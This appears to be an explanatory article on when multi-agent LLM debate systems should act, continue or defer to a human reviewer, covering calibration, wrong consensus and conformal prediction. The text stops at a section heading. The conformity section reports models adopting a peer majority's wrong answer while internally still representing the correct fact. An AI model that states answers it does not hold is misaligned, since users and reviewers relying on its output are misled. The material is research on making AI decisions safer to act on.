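# Act-or-defer decisions in multi-agent LLM debate

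## The choice between acting, continuing and deferring

In multi-agent debate, several large language models (LLMs, the kind of program behind chatbots) answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. Each model is an agent, and each pass in which every agent answers is a round. Earlier research on debate mostly asked how the agents should deliberate and when they should stop. Anyone who wants to use the answers without checking them has a different problem, which is choosing what the system should do after each round. It can act, by using the current answer with no human review; continue, by running another round; or defer, by handing the case to a human reviewer, which some papers call escalating. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a shift from asking who won the debate to asking when it is safe to act.

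### A debate, round by round

Take an invented physics question with four options. A stone falls from rest from a height of 20 metres; with gravity at 10 metres per second squared and no air resistance, does it reach the ground after 4 seconds, 2 seconds, 1.4 seconds or 1 second? (The answer is 2.)

*From Debate to Decision* uses three agents. Each first receives only the question, writes out its reasoning, and then gives a probability for every option. Software averages the agents' probabilities for each option to get a pooled probability (called "social probability" in the paper), and the option with the highest pooled probability is the current answer. In the next round, every agent receives the question again with a summary of the previous round's reasoning and probabilities, and writes a fresh set of probabilities. When the software cannot parse a response at all, it substitutes equal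 probabilities for all the options. This happened with 0.77% of responses on the paper's main benchmark.

Suppose Agent 2 omits the final square root, so in the first round it assigns a probability of 0.60 to "4 seconds". The debate might then run as follows, with each agent's column showing the probability it assigns to "2 seconds".

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Pooled, "2 seconds" | Pooled, "4 seconds" |
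|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Second | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Third | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.04 |

If the system acts once the pooled probability reaches 0.90, it continues after the first two rounds and acts after the third. This saves three of the twelve model calls possible under a four-round limit. The same exchange could instead have pulled the other two agents towards the wrong answer, "4 seconds", and the table would have looked just as reassuring.

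After the last round, the system can no longer continue and must either act or defer. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, propose that the system act at the first round that passes a reliability test, continue if a round fails and others remain, and defer if none passes. The system therefore defers only after the last round, although a different rule could allow it to give up on a hopeless case earlier. Under consensus stopping, a common alternative, the system acts as soon as the agents agree. In the version that *From Debate to Decision* uses for comparison, the system never defers, because if the agents still disagree after the last round, it acts on whichever answer is ahead.

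Continuing the debate improves accuracy mostly in the second round, when the agents first read one another's answers. On engineering questions, the majority answer of the three agents was right 67.6% of the time in the first round, 77.9% in the second, 79.6% in the third and 80.0% in the fourth. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 92.2% to 93.9% and then slowly to 94.2%. After the second round, continuing mainly serves to increase confidence in an answer or to show that the agents will not agree.

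### Three measures of a system that can defer

A single accuracy figure cannot describe a system that sometimes declines to answer. The automation rate is the share of all cases on which the system acts. Acted-on accuracy is the share of correct answers among those cases. The wrong-action rate is the share of all cases on which the system acts and is wrong. Any two of these fix the third (as long as the system acts on something):

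wrong-action rate = automation rate × (1 − acted-on accuracy)

On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of ten-option exam questions, the rule in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer* acted on 71.1% of cases and was right in 93.9% of those. It therefore acted wrongly on about 4.3% of all cases. The paper reports 4.4%, a difference small enough to be explained by rounding and by averaging over ten random splits of the data.

The wrong-action rate is a share of all cases, so it can be low simply because a system rarely acts. A system that deferred every case would have a rate of zero but would be useless. On MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning problems, the same rule had a wrong-action rate of 2.7%, lower than on MMLU-Pro, but it acted on only 9.0% of cases. Its accuracy on those cases was 70.3%, so about three in ten of the answers it used were wrong.

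For two of the rival rules, consensus stopping and a fixed confidence threshold, the paper's three reported figures do not satisfy the identity. The threshold rule on MMLU-Pro has an automation rate of 69.8% and an accuracy of 84.5%, which should give a wrong-action rate of 10.8%, but the reported rate is 15.5%, which is 100% minus the accuracy. Most likely, the scoring makes these two rules act on every case in the end, while the automation column counts only the cases that met the rule's own condition. Whatever the reason, their wrong-action rates cannot be compared directly with those of a rule that may defer.

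### Why deferral is a different skill from answering

Suppose two systems each face 1,000 questions. System A is 90% accurate and acts on every answer, so it takes 100 wrong actions. System B is 80% accurate but defers 300 cases, including 170 of its 200 errors. It acts on the other 700 and takes 30 wrong actions. Although System B is less accurate overall, it takes less than a third as many wrong actions as System A, and 95.7% of the answers it acts on are correct.

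System B owes this entirely to which cases it defers. If it had picked 300 at random, it would have removed about 60 errors and left about 140 among the other 700, and its accuracy would still have been 80%. It needs a way to rank its own answers so that the wrong ones fall mostly at the bottom. The ranking need not be perfect, since B also sends 130 correct answers to review unnecessarily. System A could defer too, and with an equally good ranking it would presumably beat B, so the example does not favour weak models as such.

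El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define a system with two separate functions, a classifier that gives an answer and a selection function that determines whether to use it. They measure the system by its "coverage", which is the automation rate, and its "risk", which for right-or-wrong answers is one minus the acted-on accuracy. (The literature on prediction sets uses "coverage" for something else.) Improving the classifier is a different task from improving the selection function. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, remark that in safety-critical uses, estimating when a model errs can matter as much as its average performance.

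### What the costs imply

System B takes 70 fewer wrong actions but requires 300 reviews. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a wrong action and a review each cost. The rule for deciding goes back to C. K. Chow's work on character recognition in the 1950s. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) then gave an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between error and rejection rates.

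The derivation takes a few lines. Let a wrong action cost c_w and a review cost c_d, and let p be the probability that the current answer is correct. Acting costs nothing if the answer is right and c_w if it is wrong, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_w. Deferring costs c_d either way, if one takes the reviewer to be always right, which real reviewers are not. Acting is at least as cheap when

(1 − p) × c_w ≤ c_d, or equivalently p ≥ 1 − c_d/c_w.

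If a wrong action carries a loss of 50 and a review a loss of 5, the threshold for acting is 1 − 5/50 = 0.90. At p = 0.97, acting has an expected loss of 1.5, well below that of a review. At p = 0.80, the expected loss is 10, twice that of a review. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses. It rises towards 1 as the loss from a review shrinks relative to the loss from an error, and if the two are equal, there is never a reason to ask for a review.

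With these costs, System A's 100 errors cost 5,000. System B's errors cost 1,500 and its reviews another 1,500, for a total of 3,000. If the cost of a review rises to 15, B's total becomes 6,000 and A is the better choice. The two systems break even when a review costs a little under 12. *Learning with Rejection* gives more familiar examples of the cost of abstaining, such as additional medical tests or routing a caller to a customer representative, and notes that this cost is often more acceptable than the cost of a mistake.

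Chow's rule compares only acting and deferring, but the same accounting can include continuing the debate. Suppose p is 0.80 after some round, so deferring, at a cost of 5, is better than acting. One more round would raise p to 0.98 or lower it to 0.62, with equal chances. In the first case the system would act, at an expected cost of 1; in the second it would defer, at a cost of 5. The average is 3, which is 2 less than the cost of deferring now, so the round is worth running if it costs less than 2. If the round could move p only to 0.85 or 0.75, the system would defer in either case, so the round would have no benefit. Neither of the two debate papers includes the cost of a round in its stopping rule. Both rules continue the debate until a case qualifies for action or the rounds run out.

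Costs can be hard to state, especially when, as Franc and colleagues point out, errors and rejections come in different units. For example, it is hard to compare a missed diagnosis with an hour of a doctor's time. One alternative is to cap the error rate among the answers the system uses and automate as many cases as the cap allows. Another is to require a minimum automation rate and make as few errors as possible, which suits a review team that can handle only so many cases a day. Franc and colleagues prove that the best strategy has the same form in both of these versions and in the cost-based one: give the best available answer if its expected loss is below a threshold, and reject otherwise, with some freedom for cases exactly at the threshold. The versions differ in how they set the threshold. A wrong-action budget, β, is similar to the cap on the error rate, but it limits wrong actions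 as a share of all cases, including deferred ones.

### Where a trustworthy probability comes from

All of this assumes that p is known. El-Yaniv and Wiener note that Chow's analysis takes the underlying probabilities to be completely known. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed that when these probabilities are estimated, errors in them can prevent Chow's rule from giving the best trade-off between mistakes and rejections.

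A debate's pooled probability, which was 0.94 after the third round in the example, can't be assumed to equal p. It is an average of figures that three models wrote when prompted, and nothing in the procedure ensures that answers with a pooled probability of 0.94 are correct 94% of the time. The value also depends on which definition is used. The main text of *Budgeted Act-or-Defer* defines the pooled probability as the average of the agents' probabilities, while its implementation appendix computes it as the share of agents that chose the option. Under the second definition, the falling-stone debate reaches 1.00 in the second round, when all three agents first rank "2 seconds" highest, and the system acts one round earlier.

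The paper's results fit the first definition better. If the 0.90 threshold applied to vote share, three agents would have to be unanimous to meet it, so it would have acted on exactly the same cases as consensus stopping. On MMLU-Pro, however, the threshold acted on 69.8% of cases and consensus stopping on 94.5%.

The remedy is to check the debate's pooled probabilities against a calibration set, a collection of past cases with known answers. The operator runs the debate on each case and records the pooled probability and whether the answer was correct. Suppose 200 past cases had a pooled probability near 0.94 and the answer was correct in 160 of them. The cost rule should then use about 0.80 for a similar new case. If acting on a wrong answer costs 50 and deferring costs 5, a system that used 0.94 would expect acting to cost 3 and would act. With 0.80, the expected cost of acting is 10,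 so the case should go to a reviewer.

The estimate of p only has to be accurate enough to show which side of the threshold p lies on. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification (2020)* illustrates, when the penalty for rejecting is a fifth of the penalty for an error, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both exceed the threshold of 0.80.

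Past cases are informative about a new case only if it is of the same kind. This condition is usually formalized as exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration cases and new cases together would not change their joint distribution. Randomly splitting a benchmark into calibration and test questions satisfies it. Calibrating on one year's exam and then answering the next year's may break it, as *From Debate to Decision* notes. The debate procedure must also stay the same, because new models or prompts would change what a pooled probability of 0.94 means. The condition applies across separate questions, so agents can still influence one another within a single debate.

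### The shared experimental set-up

Mengdie Flora Wang, Haochen Xie, Guanghui Wang and Jae Oh Woo, all at the Generative AI Innovation Center of Amazon Web Services (AWS), co-wrote both debate papers. Their co-authors include others at AWS and a group at the bank HSBC on *From Debate to Decision*, and a researcher at General Motors on *Budgeted Act-or-Defer*.

Both papers use the same three agents: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1, and Alibaba's Qwen-3 32B. The agents debate for four rounds, which one paper numbers from 0 to 3 and the other from 1 to 4. All the tests are multiple-choice. Both papers use MMLU-Pro (8,312 questions from eight subjects), LogiQA (8,678 logical reasoning questions), and GPQA (546 graduate-level science questions). *Budgeted Act-or-Defer* also uses ARC-Challenge, BIG-Bench Hard, and MuSR.

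Each paper uses a random half of its data for calibration and the other half for testing, but the calibration sets differ in size. *From Debate to Decision* calibrates each MMLU-Pro subject separately, which leaves 399 calibration cases for psychology. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer* pools the eight subjects, which gives it more than 4,000 calibration cases, and sets aside a fifth of them to estimate one of the corrections in its rule.

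Because the two papers have so much in common, a finding that appears in both is not an independent replication. The models also date from 2025 and are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026. The cost rule and the arithmetic of the three measures hold for any model, but the accuracies and the rate at which agents agree on a wrong answer do not carry over, so a newer group of agents would need its own calibration set.

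## What agreement and stated confidence reveal about correctness

After each round, the system has to judge an answer without knowing the correct one. It can check whether the agents agree, whether their answers have stopped changing, and what probabilities they state. Agreement, stable answers and high stated probabilities usually accompany correct answers. But agents that have read one another's reasoning can converge on the same wrong answer, and all three signals then get stronger even though the answer is wrong.

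### Unanimous agreement

Agents are unanimous when they all consider the same option most probable. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang and colleagues tracked unanimity over four rounds of debate on 4,158 MMLU-Pro test questions. The agents disagreed on 1,963 of them in the first round. They had reached wrong consensus, meaning unanimous agreement on an incorrect answer, on 278 of these disputed questions after the second round, 414 after the third, and 469 (23.9%) after the fourth.

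Another 117 questions ended in wrong consensus without any initial dispute, bringing the total to 586. The agents reached correct consensus on 3,434 questions, so unanimous answers were right 85.4% of the time. They were still split on the remaining 138, and the paper's accuracy figures imply that the leading answer was right on 61 of those, or 44%. Unanimity is clearly informative, but by the fourth round the agents were unanimous on nearly every question, so deferring the 138 split cases and acting on the rest would raise accuracy only from 84.1% to 85.4%.

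Of the 2,195 questions on which the agents agreed from the start, 5.3% ended in wrong consensus, compared with about a quarter of those they first disputed and later agreed on. Disputed questions are presumably harder, so the gap does not prove that reading other agents' answers caused the errors. Still, agreement that the agents reach separately deserves more trust than agreement they reach after an exchange, and consensus stopping acts on both kinds.

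| Questions | Disputed in first round | Disputed, then wrong consensus | Share of unanimous answers wrong, fourth round | Accuracy of consensus stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 256 | 31 (12.1%) | 5.3% | 94.9% |
| Physics | 313 | 50 (16.0%) | 9.2% | 90.9% |
| Chemistry | 288 | 55 (19.1%) | 11.3% | 90.0% |
| Engineering | 312 | 75 (24.0%) | 18.1% | 82.6% |
| Economics | 135 | 35 (25.9%) | 12.1% | 87.9% |
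| Health | 145 | 46 (31.7%) | 16.7% | 84.8% |
| Psychology | 126 | 42 (33.3%) | 17.4% | 83.7% |
| Law | 388 | 135 (34.8%) | 32.0% | 67.9% |
| LogiQA | 1,810 | 635 (35.1%) | 24.9% | 75.6% |
| GPQA | 190 | 55 (28.9%) | 24.9% | 75.3% |

The last column covers only cases that consensus stopping settled before the final round, on average between the first and second rounds. In law, it was right in 67.9% of these cases, hardly better than the 66.1% the system would have scored by using the leading fourth-round answer to every law question. In mathematics, the two figures were 94.9% and 94.2%. Agreement on a mathematics answer is fairly safe mainly because these agents are good at mathematics.

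The overall error rate among unanimous answers changed little when the same researchers replaced Qwen-3 32B with Amazon's Nova Pro and ran five rounds on five of the subjects. The new trio gave 2,845 unanimous answers, and 14.9% of them were wrong, compared with 14.2% for the original trio on the same subjects. Two of the three agents were the same in both trios, so this is a limited test of whether the rate holds for other models.

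### Why errors spread between agents

If three agents are each right 80% of the time and err independently, all three will be right on 51.2% of questions and all wrong on 0.8%. Even if they always chose the same wrong option when all were wrong, only 1.5% of their unanimous answers would be incorrect. The observed rate of 14.6% is almost ten times as high.

Part of the excess can arise without communication, since a misleading question can fool several models separately. *From Debate to Decision* attributes the errors that appear during debate to social reinforcement, but its counts cannot establish this because they do not distinguish between two cases. An agent that was right at first may have given way to the others, which would be a loss caused by conformity. Or all three agents may have started with different wrong answers and settled on one of them, in which case there was no correct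 answer to lose.

Controlled experiments can isolate conformity by fixing what the other agents say. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) adapted Solomon Asch's psychology experiments, in which actors unanimously gave a wrong answer to see whether a real participant would follow. Scripted peers replaced the actors, and a language model replaced the participant. The model answered a question that depended on an intermediate fact. For example, naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands requires first identifying France. The peers all gave a wrong answer that would follow from a different intermediate fact. The researchers examined the model's internal activations as it answered to see which intermediate fact they represented.

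Models that adopted the majority's answer often still represented the original fact. When the researchers hid each model's own earlier answer, their measure of this representation ranged from 0.25 to 0.43 across four models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored only 0.03 when its earlier answer was visible, but its score rose into that range when the answer was hidden. The model could therefore work out the original fact from the question alone while stating the majority's answer. A unanimous vote may contain fewer than three independent judgments even when each agent has the information to dissent.

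Small changes to the procedure also had a large effect. Qwen3.5-4B yielded on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89% when it could not. The wrong-consensus rates in the table may therefore depend heavily on what each agent sees. In the AWS debates, each agent can see its own previous response because the summary includes every agent's. The models that Ni and Zou name are small, and a larger model may yield less often.

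Weak models seem to be poor at correcting one another. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which weak models corrected only 3.6% of biased stances during debate. Showing agents only the confident answers may not solve this. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) warns that such filtering can worsen blind conformity because the confidence measures are unreliable. The filter would let through confident errors and might remove correct answers given with low confidence.

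### Whether debate beats a vote

These debates also improved the answers overall. On the same 4,158 questions, the leading answer was wrong on 857 in the first round and 663 in the fourth. However, 586 of those 663 wrong answers were now unanimous, so nearly nine in ten of the remaining errors had no dissenting agent to reveal them.

Much of the gain may come from models making another attempt at the question rather than from the exchange between agents. *From Debate to Decision* also tested each model alone, letting it review and revise its own answer over several rounds. On engineering questions, DeepSeek-R1 improved from 58.4% to 78.3% this way, while the full debate reached 80.0%. Across the eight subjects, the debate's advantage over DeepSeek-R1 revising alone ranged from −0.1 to 2.5 percentage points.

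The vote used for comparison is also a weak baseline. It combines three first-round answers, whereas a four-round debate uses twelve model calls, so a vote among twelve independent answers would be a fairer comparison. In engineering, the three-way vote was right 67.6% of the time, less often than Claude Haiku 4.5 alone (70.1%), presumably because Qwen-3 32B was right only 50.5% of the time. Debate, unlike a simple vote, lets a weak agent learn from a stronger one.

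In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) removed that difference in strength by using five copies of the same model. They compared a majority vote on the initial answers with debates of two, three and five rounds, on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1% and voting averaged 76.9%. The best form of debate averaged 73.8% after two rounds and fell to 70.5% after five. With Llama-3.1-8B, voting averaged 72.4% and the best debate averaged 69.9%.

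The largest loss was in arithmetic. An initial majority vote among the Qwen agents was right 99% of the time, but the group was right only 67% of the time after three rounds in which every agent read every other agent's answer. The agents must therefore have abandoned many correct answers during debate. Debate did better than voting on commonsense questions, where the Qwen agents scored 85.7% after two rounds against 83.0% for voting, and it brought smaller gains in formal logic and professional medicine.

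Choi and colleagues explain the weak results with a model in which each agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each option. The agent's probability for an option is that option's share of the total. After reading its peers' answers, the agent adds one to an option's count for every peer that chose it.

Suppose there are two options, and every agent starts with a count of 6 for the right one and 4 for the wrong one, giving it a 0.60 probability of answering correctly. If an agent reads five answers, including its own, three will be right on average. Adding them brings its average counts to 9 and 6, so the average probability stays at 0.60. In a particular debate, though, four of the five answers might be right, which raises the agent's probability to 0.67. If only one is right, the probability falls to 0.47, and the agent becomes more likely to choose the wrong option.

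In Choi and colleagues' model of debate, an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its present value. Debate changes individual beliefs without improving them on average, because a wrong answer adds as much to the counts behind those beliefs as a right one. With enough voters, a vote can turn a small advantage for the right option into a reliable result. With four options and a lead of 0.20 for the right one, the guarantee they prove in their main text applies only above 100 agents, although they give a separate result for small groups.

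Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, each agent infers an interpretation of the task and bases its answer on it. They assume that the true interpretation makes both the task and a correct answer more probable than any false interpretation does. They prove that if at least one initial response reflects the true interpretation, debate ends with higher accuracy than a majority vote on the initial answers.

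The disagreement stems from different assumptions about how agents react to what they read. In Hu and colleagues' model, a response that reflects the true interpretation moves other agents towards it, whereas in Choi and colleagues' model, agents only count answers. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) reconciles the two by limiting the martingale result to symmetrical debates, in which similar agents all influence one another equally. Its own design breaks the symmetry by making one agent the leader and the others supporters.

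Real debates probably contain both kinds of influence. Hu and colleagues also assume that the agents' responses are independent once the interpretation is fixed, and they acknowledge that copying would violate this assumption. Ni and Zou's experiment suggests that this violation is common in at least some models. Choi and colleagues improved debate by making correct responses more influential than misleading ones, so a better-designed debate could still help despite their martingale result. But the length of a debate is not a good reason to trust its conclusion unless the debate has some way of giving good reasoning more weight.

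### Answers that stop changing

A second signal is stability. The simplest way to measure it is to compare the current answer with the previous round's, or to count how many rounds the same answer has led. Once the answer stops changing, another round seems unnecessary.

Hu and colleagues built a more elaborate test for groups of LLM judges. For each of many questions, they count how many of the k judges are correct in a given round. An ordinary binomial distribution would describe these counts if a judge had the same chance of being right on every question. A Beta-Binomial distribution lets that chance vary, and a mixture of two such distributions can represent two clusters, such as one in which nearly all the judges are right and one in which most are wrong. For round t, the model is

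S_t ~ w_t × BB(k, α₁, β₁) + (1 − w_t) × BB(k, α₂, β₂)

where S_t is the number of correct judges, w_t is the weight of the first cluster, and each pair of α and β sets the shape of a cluster. (This β has nothing to do with a wrong-action budget.) After every round, an iterative procedure estimates all five parameters again. The test then compares the new distribution of correctness rates with the previous one using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distribution curves. When the distance stays small, the debate stops.

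Suppose the share of questions with a correctness rate below one half is 26% after the second round, 21% after the third and 20% after the fourth. If the curves for consecutive rounds are furthest apart at a correctness rate of one half, the distance between them falls from 0.05 to 0.01. A test with a cutoff of 0.02 would stop the debate after the fourth round, with a fifth of the questions still in the mostly wrong cluster. Its result would correctly indicate that more debate was unlikely to help, but not that the answers were right.

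The AWS debates on engineering show the same pattern. Accuracy had almost stopped rising by the fourth round, with one answer in five still wrong. Errors may persist because once all the agents agree, the next summary contains no opposing argument, and an agent would have to find the mistake again by itself.

Hu and colleagues' test is also limited for act-or-defer decisions because it describes a whole collection of questions. It can indicate how many rounds to run, but not which individual answers to trust. It also requires known answers, since it counts correct judgments. An operator could run it on a calibration set to choose the number of rounds, then use another signal to decide whether to act on each new case.

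### Pooling the agents' probabilities

Unanimity and stability ignore how sure the agents are. Three agents that each give an answer a probability of 0.51 are as unanimous as three that each give it 0.99. The pooled probability keeps this information. Written out for N agents and an option y, it is

P(y) = (1/N) × [π₁(y) + π₂(y) + … + π_N(y)]

where π_i(y) is the probability that agent i states for y. Statisticians call this kind of average a linear opinion pool. It can even produce a different winner from a vote, as in this invented case:

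| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Agent 2 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Agent 3 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Pooled | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.08 |

Option A wins a vote by two to one, but B has the highest pooled probability because Agent 3 is much surer than the others. This is an improvement only if Agent 3's confidence is justified. When all the agents rank the same option first, the pooled probabilities also rank it first, so pooling cannot correct a wrong consensus. It can only show that the agents are less sure than their agreement suggests.

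*From Debate to Decision* includes a theorem on how much agents' probabilities can change without changing the leading option. If each of agent i's probabilities changes by at most ε_i, each pooled probability changes by at most the average of the ε_i. The leader can fall by that average while the runner-up rises by it, so the gap between them can shrink by at most twice the average. If the gap was originally larger than twice the average, the leader stays the same.

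In the example, B leads A by about 0.117. B stays ahead if all three agents change each of their probabilities by less than 0.058. If only Agent 3 changes its probabilities, B stays ahead as long as each changes by less than 0.175. If Agent 3's probability for B fell by 0.175 to 0.725 and its probability for A rose by 0.175 to 0.225, the two options would tie.

The theorem is useful against small fluctuations, such as those from rewording a prompt, but not against an error that the agents share. If all three agents assign 0.98 to a wrong answer, the gap is so large that small fluctuations won't change that answer.

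*From Debate to Decision* also tries replacing equal weights with ones that favor agents with low entropy. Each agent's weight is proportional to e^(−H), where H is its entropy, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are. In the example, the weights are about 0.28, 0.27 and 0.46, which raises B's pooled probability from 0.52 to 0.59.

Across the eight MMLU-Pro subjects, this weighting changed the final-round accuracy of the answers the system would act on by an average of only 0.4 percentage points. One likely explanation is that few disagreements remain by then. When agents give nearly the same probabilities, any weighting produces nearly the same average. Weighting by entropy might matter more in the first round, but it would also give an overconfident agent more influence then.

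The choice between averaging probabilities and counting votes, on which the main text and appendix of *Budgeted Act-or-Defer* differ, matters far more. The paper summarises each debate by two numbers, the highest pooled probability and its lead over the second highest. If these came from votes, three agents could produce only three combinations:

| Votes | Highest share | Lead over second |
|---|---|---|
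| All three agree | 1 | 1 |
| Two against one | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| All three differ | 1/3 | 0 |

Every unanimous case would then look the same, so no rule based on the two numbers could separate wrong consensus from correct consensus. A system built from the method in the appendix would therefore be much cruder than the one apparently tested in the paper.

### How well stated probabilities match accuracy

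In a well-calibrated set of probabilities, answers given a probability of 0.95, for example, are right 95% of the time. *From Debate to Decision* reports results that allow a partial check of calibration. Three agents can reach a pooled probability of at least 0.95 only if each gives the answer at least 0.85, so all such answers are unanimous. The paper reports the share of unanimous answers that fell below 0.95 in the fourth round, separately for right and wrong answers, and the shares at or above 0.95 follow by subtraction.

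Of the 2,634 answers with a pooled probability of at least 0.95, 121 (4.6%) were wrong, which seems close to the error rate those probabilities imply. But the rate varied widely by subject. It was 2.3% in mathematics (14 of 605), 8.2% in economics (24 of 293) and 18.3% in law (19 of 104).

When the agents are badly wrong, debate tends to further reduce the small probability they give the correct answer. In the paper's calibration data for law, the correct answer had a pooled probability of 0.02 or less on about 5% of questions after the first round. After the fourth round, the cutoff for the same share of questions was 0.003. In engineering, it fell from 0.025 to 0.005.

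On easier material, debate moves the probabilities toward the correct answer. On about nine in ten mathematics questions, the correct answer had a pooled probability of at least 0.395 after the first round and at least 0.874 after the fourth. Debate makes the probabilities more extreme in both subjects, so an increase in confidence from one round to the next is by itself weak evidence of correctness.

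If a wrong action costs 50 and a review costs 5, as before, a system that treated the pooled probabilities as accurate would act on all 104 law answers with a probability of 0.95 or higher. This would cost an average of about 9.1 per case, nearly twice as much as a review.

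## Acting when a calibrated set contains one answer

Because a high pooled probability is much less reliable in law than in mathematics, a system has to use past cases to set a separate confidence threshold for each subject. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer developed from the late 1990s, can do this with almost any predictive model. It returns a prediction set, a group of answers that contains the correct one with a probability the operator chooses, called the coverage.

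In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang and colleagues apply conformal prediction to a debate's pooled probabilities, a method they call Conformal Social Choice. The system acts when the prediction set contains exactly one answer.

### From a debate to a set of answers

The operator first chooses α, the share of sets that may miss the correct answer. Setting α to 0.05 means aiming for 95% coverage. The procedure then runs separately for each subject and each round:

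1. The operator runs the debate on n calibration cases and notes the pooled probability of each case's correct answer.
2. Each case gets a score of 1 minus that probability. A score near 0 means that the agents backed the correct answer, and a score near 1 means that they had all but ruled it out.
3. The operator sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold, q̂. The half-brackets mean rounding up.
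4. For a new case, the software scores every option in the same way and keeps those that score q̂ or less. An option therefore stays in the set if its pooled probability is at least 1 − q̂.
5. The system acts on a set with one answer, defers a set with several, and sends an empty set to a full human review as a possible anomaly.

Engineering has 484 calibration cases. With α = 0.05, the threshold is the 461st-lowest score, because 485 × 0.95 = 460.75, which rounds up to 461. 23 cases lie above it. In the fourth round the threshold was 0.995, so any option with a pooled probability of at least 0.005 stays in the set.

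*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) uses the same score and threshold for an image classifier. It calls this method split conformal prediction, which is the most widely used version of conformal prediction. Wang and colleagues therefore claim no new theorem. In the abstract of a related version for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, they describe their contribution as working out what to calibrate, namely the whole group's output rather than each agent's.

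### Why the sets reach their coverage

The 484 engineering scores and the still-unknown score of a new case's correct answer make 485 scores in total. If the cases are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 485 places in the ranking (ignoring ties for now). The set includes the correct answer whenever its score is no higher than the 461st-lowest calibration score, which happens when it is among the lowest 461 of the 485 scores. The probability of this is 461/485, or 95.05%.

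The same argument works for any n. The position in step 3 is at least (n + 1)(1 − α), so dividing it by n + 1 gives coverage of at least 1 − α. Ties can only raise coverage. Without ties, coverage is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so it is very close to the target when the calibration set is large. When the set is too small, the position in step 3 is higher than n, and the method has to keep every option. For α = 0.05, this happens with fewer than 19 cases.

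The coverage guarantee does not depend on how good the agents' probabilities are. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even random scores would produce valid coverage, because the sets would grow until they contained the right answer often enough.

The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases, so coverage with any one calibration set can fall below it. With 484 calibration cases and 485 test cases, the ranking argument implies that measured coverage should vary across splits with a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points. Wang and colleagues repeated the split 20 times for engineering in the fourth round and found mean coverage of 95.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Across all eight MMLU-Pro subjects and all four rounds, mean coverage ranged from 94.4% to 95.6% at α = 0.05 and from 88.7% to 91.0% at α = 0.10. These results are in line with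 the theorem for random splits of the same benchmark.

### How much doubt stops the system

At a threshold of 0.995, even slight disagreement among agents can make the system defer. Suppose two engineering agents give an answer a probability of 1.00, and the third gives it 0.98 and another option 0.02. The second option's pooled probability is 0.02/3, or about 0.0067. Because this exceeds 0.005 (1 − 0.995), the set contains two answers and the system defers, even though the leading answer has a pooled probability of 0.993.

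Where the threshold is this high, the decision depends on the runner-up rather than the leader. In the falling-stone debate, "2 seconds" had a pooled probability of 0.94 after the third round and "4 seconds" had 0.04. The paper's physics threshold for that round was 0.957, so an option needed at least 0.043 to stay in, and the system would act. The engineering threshold was 0.990, which would keep "4 seconds" in the set and send the same debate to a reviewer. (The stone question has four options and these thresholds come from ten-option questions, so the comparison only illustrates the arithmetic.)

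Mathematics has much lower thresholds, and there the rule behaves quite differently. In this invented case, one agent disagrees with the other two:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Agent 2 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Agent 3 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Pooled | 0.67 | 0.25 |

At α = 0.05, the fourth-round threshold for mathematics was 0.740, so an option needed a pooled probability of at least 0.26 to enter the set. With only A in the set, the system acted despite the split vote. At α = 0.10, the threshold was 0.126 and an option needed at least 0.874. Neither option qualified, which left the set empty, so the system deferred even though α = 0.10 is the looser setting.

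The agents answer about 94% of mathematics questions correctly, which is above the 90% coverage target at α = 0.10. Sets that always kept the leading answer would exceed the target, so the calibrated threshold of 0.874 excludes some leading answers. It excludes the majority's answer in every two-to-one split, because the dissenting agent gives that answer a probability of at most 0.50, which limits the pooled probability to 0.83 even if the other two agents are certain. Two answers cannot both reach the threshold, so each set contains at most one. The average fourth-round set at this setting contained 0.98 answers, so about 2% of the sets must have been empty.

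*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) treats a set with several answers as an "ambiguity" rejection and an empty set as a "novelty" rejection, meaning that the case resembles none of the possible answers closely enough. The anomaly label in Conformal Social Choice follows the same idea. In mathematics at α = 0.10, however, an empty set often means only that one of three agents disagreed, so a reviewer should not take it as a sign that the question is strange.

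### What coverage promises about actions

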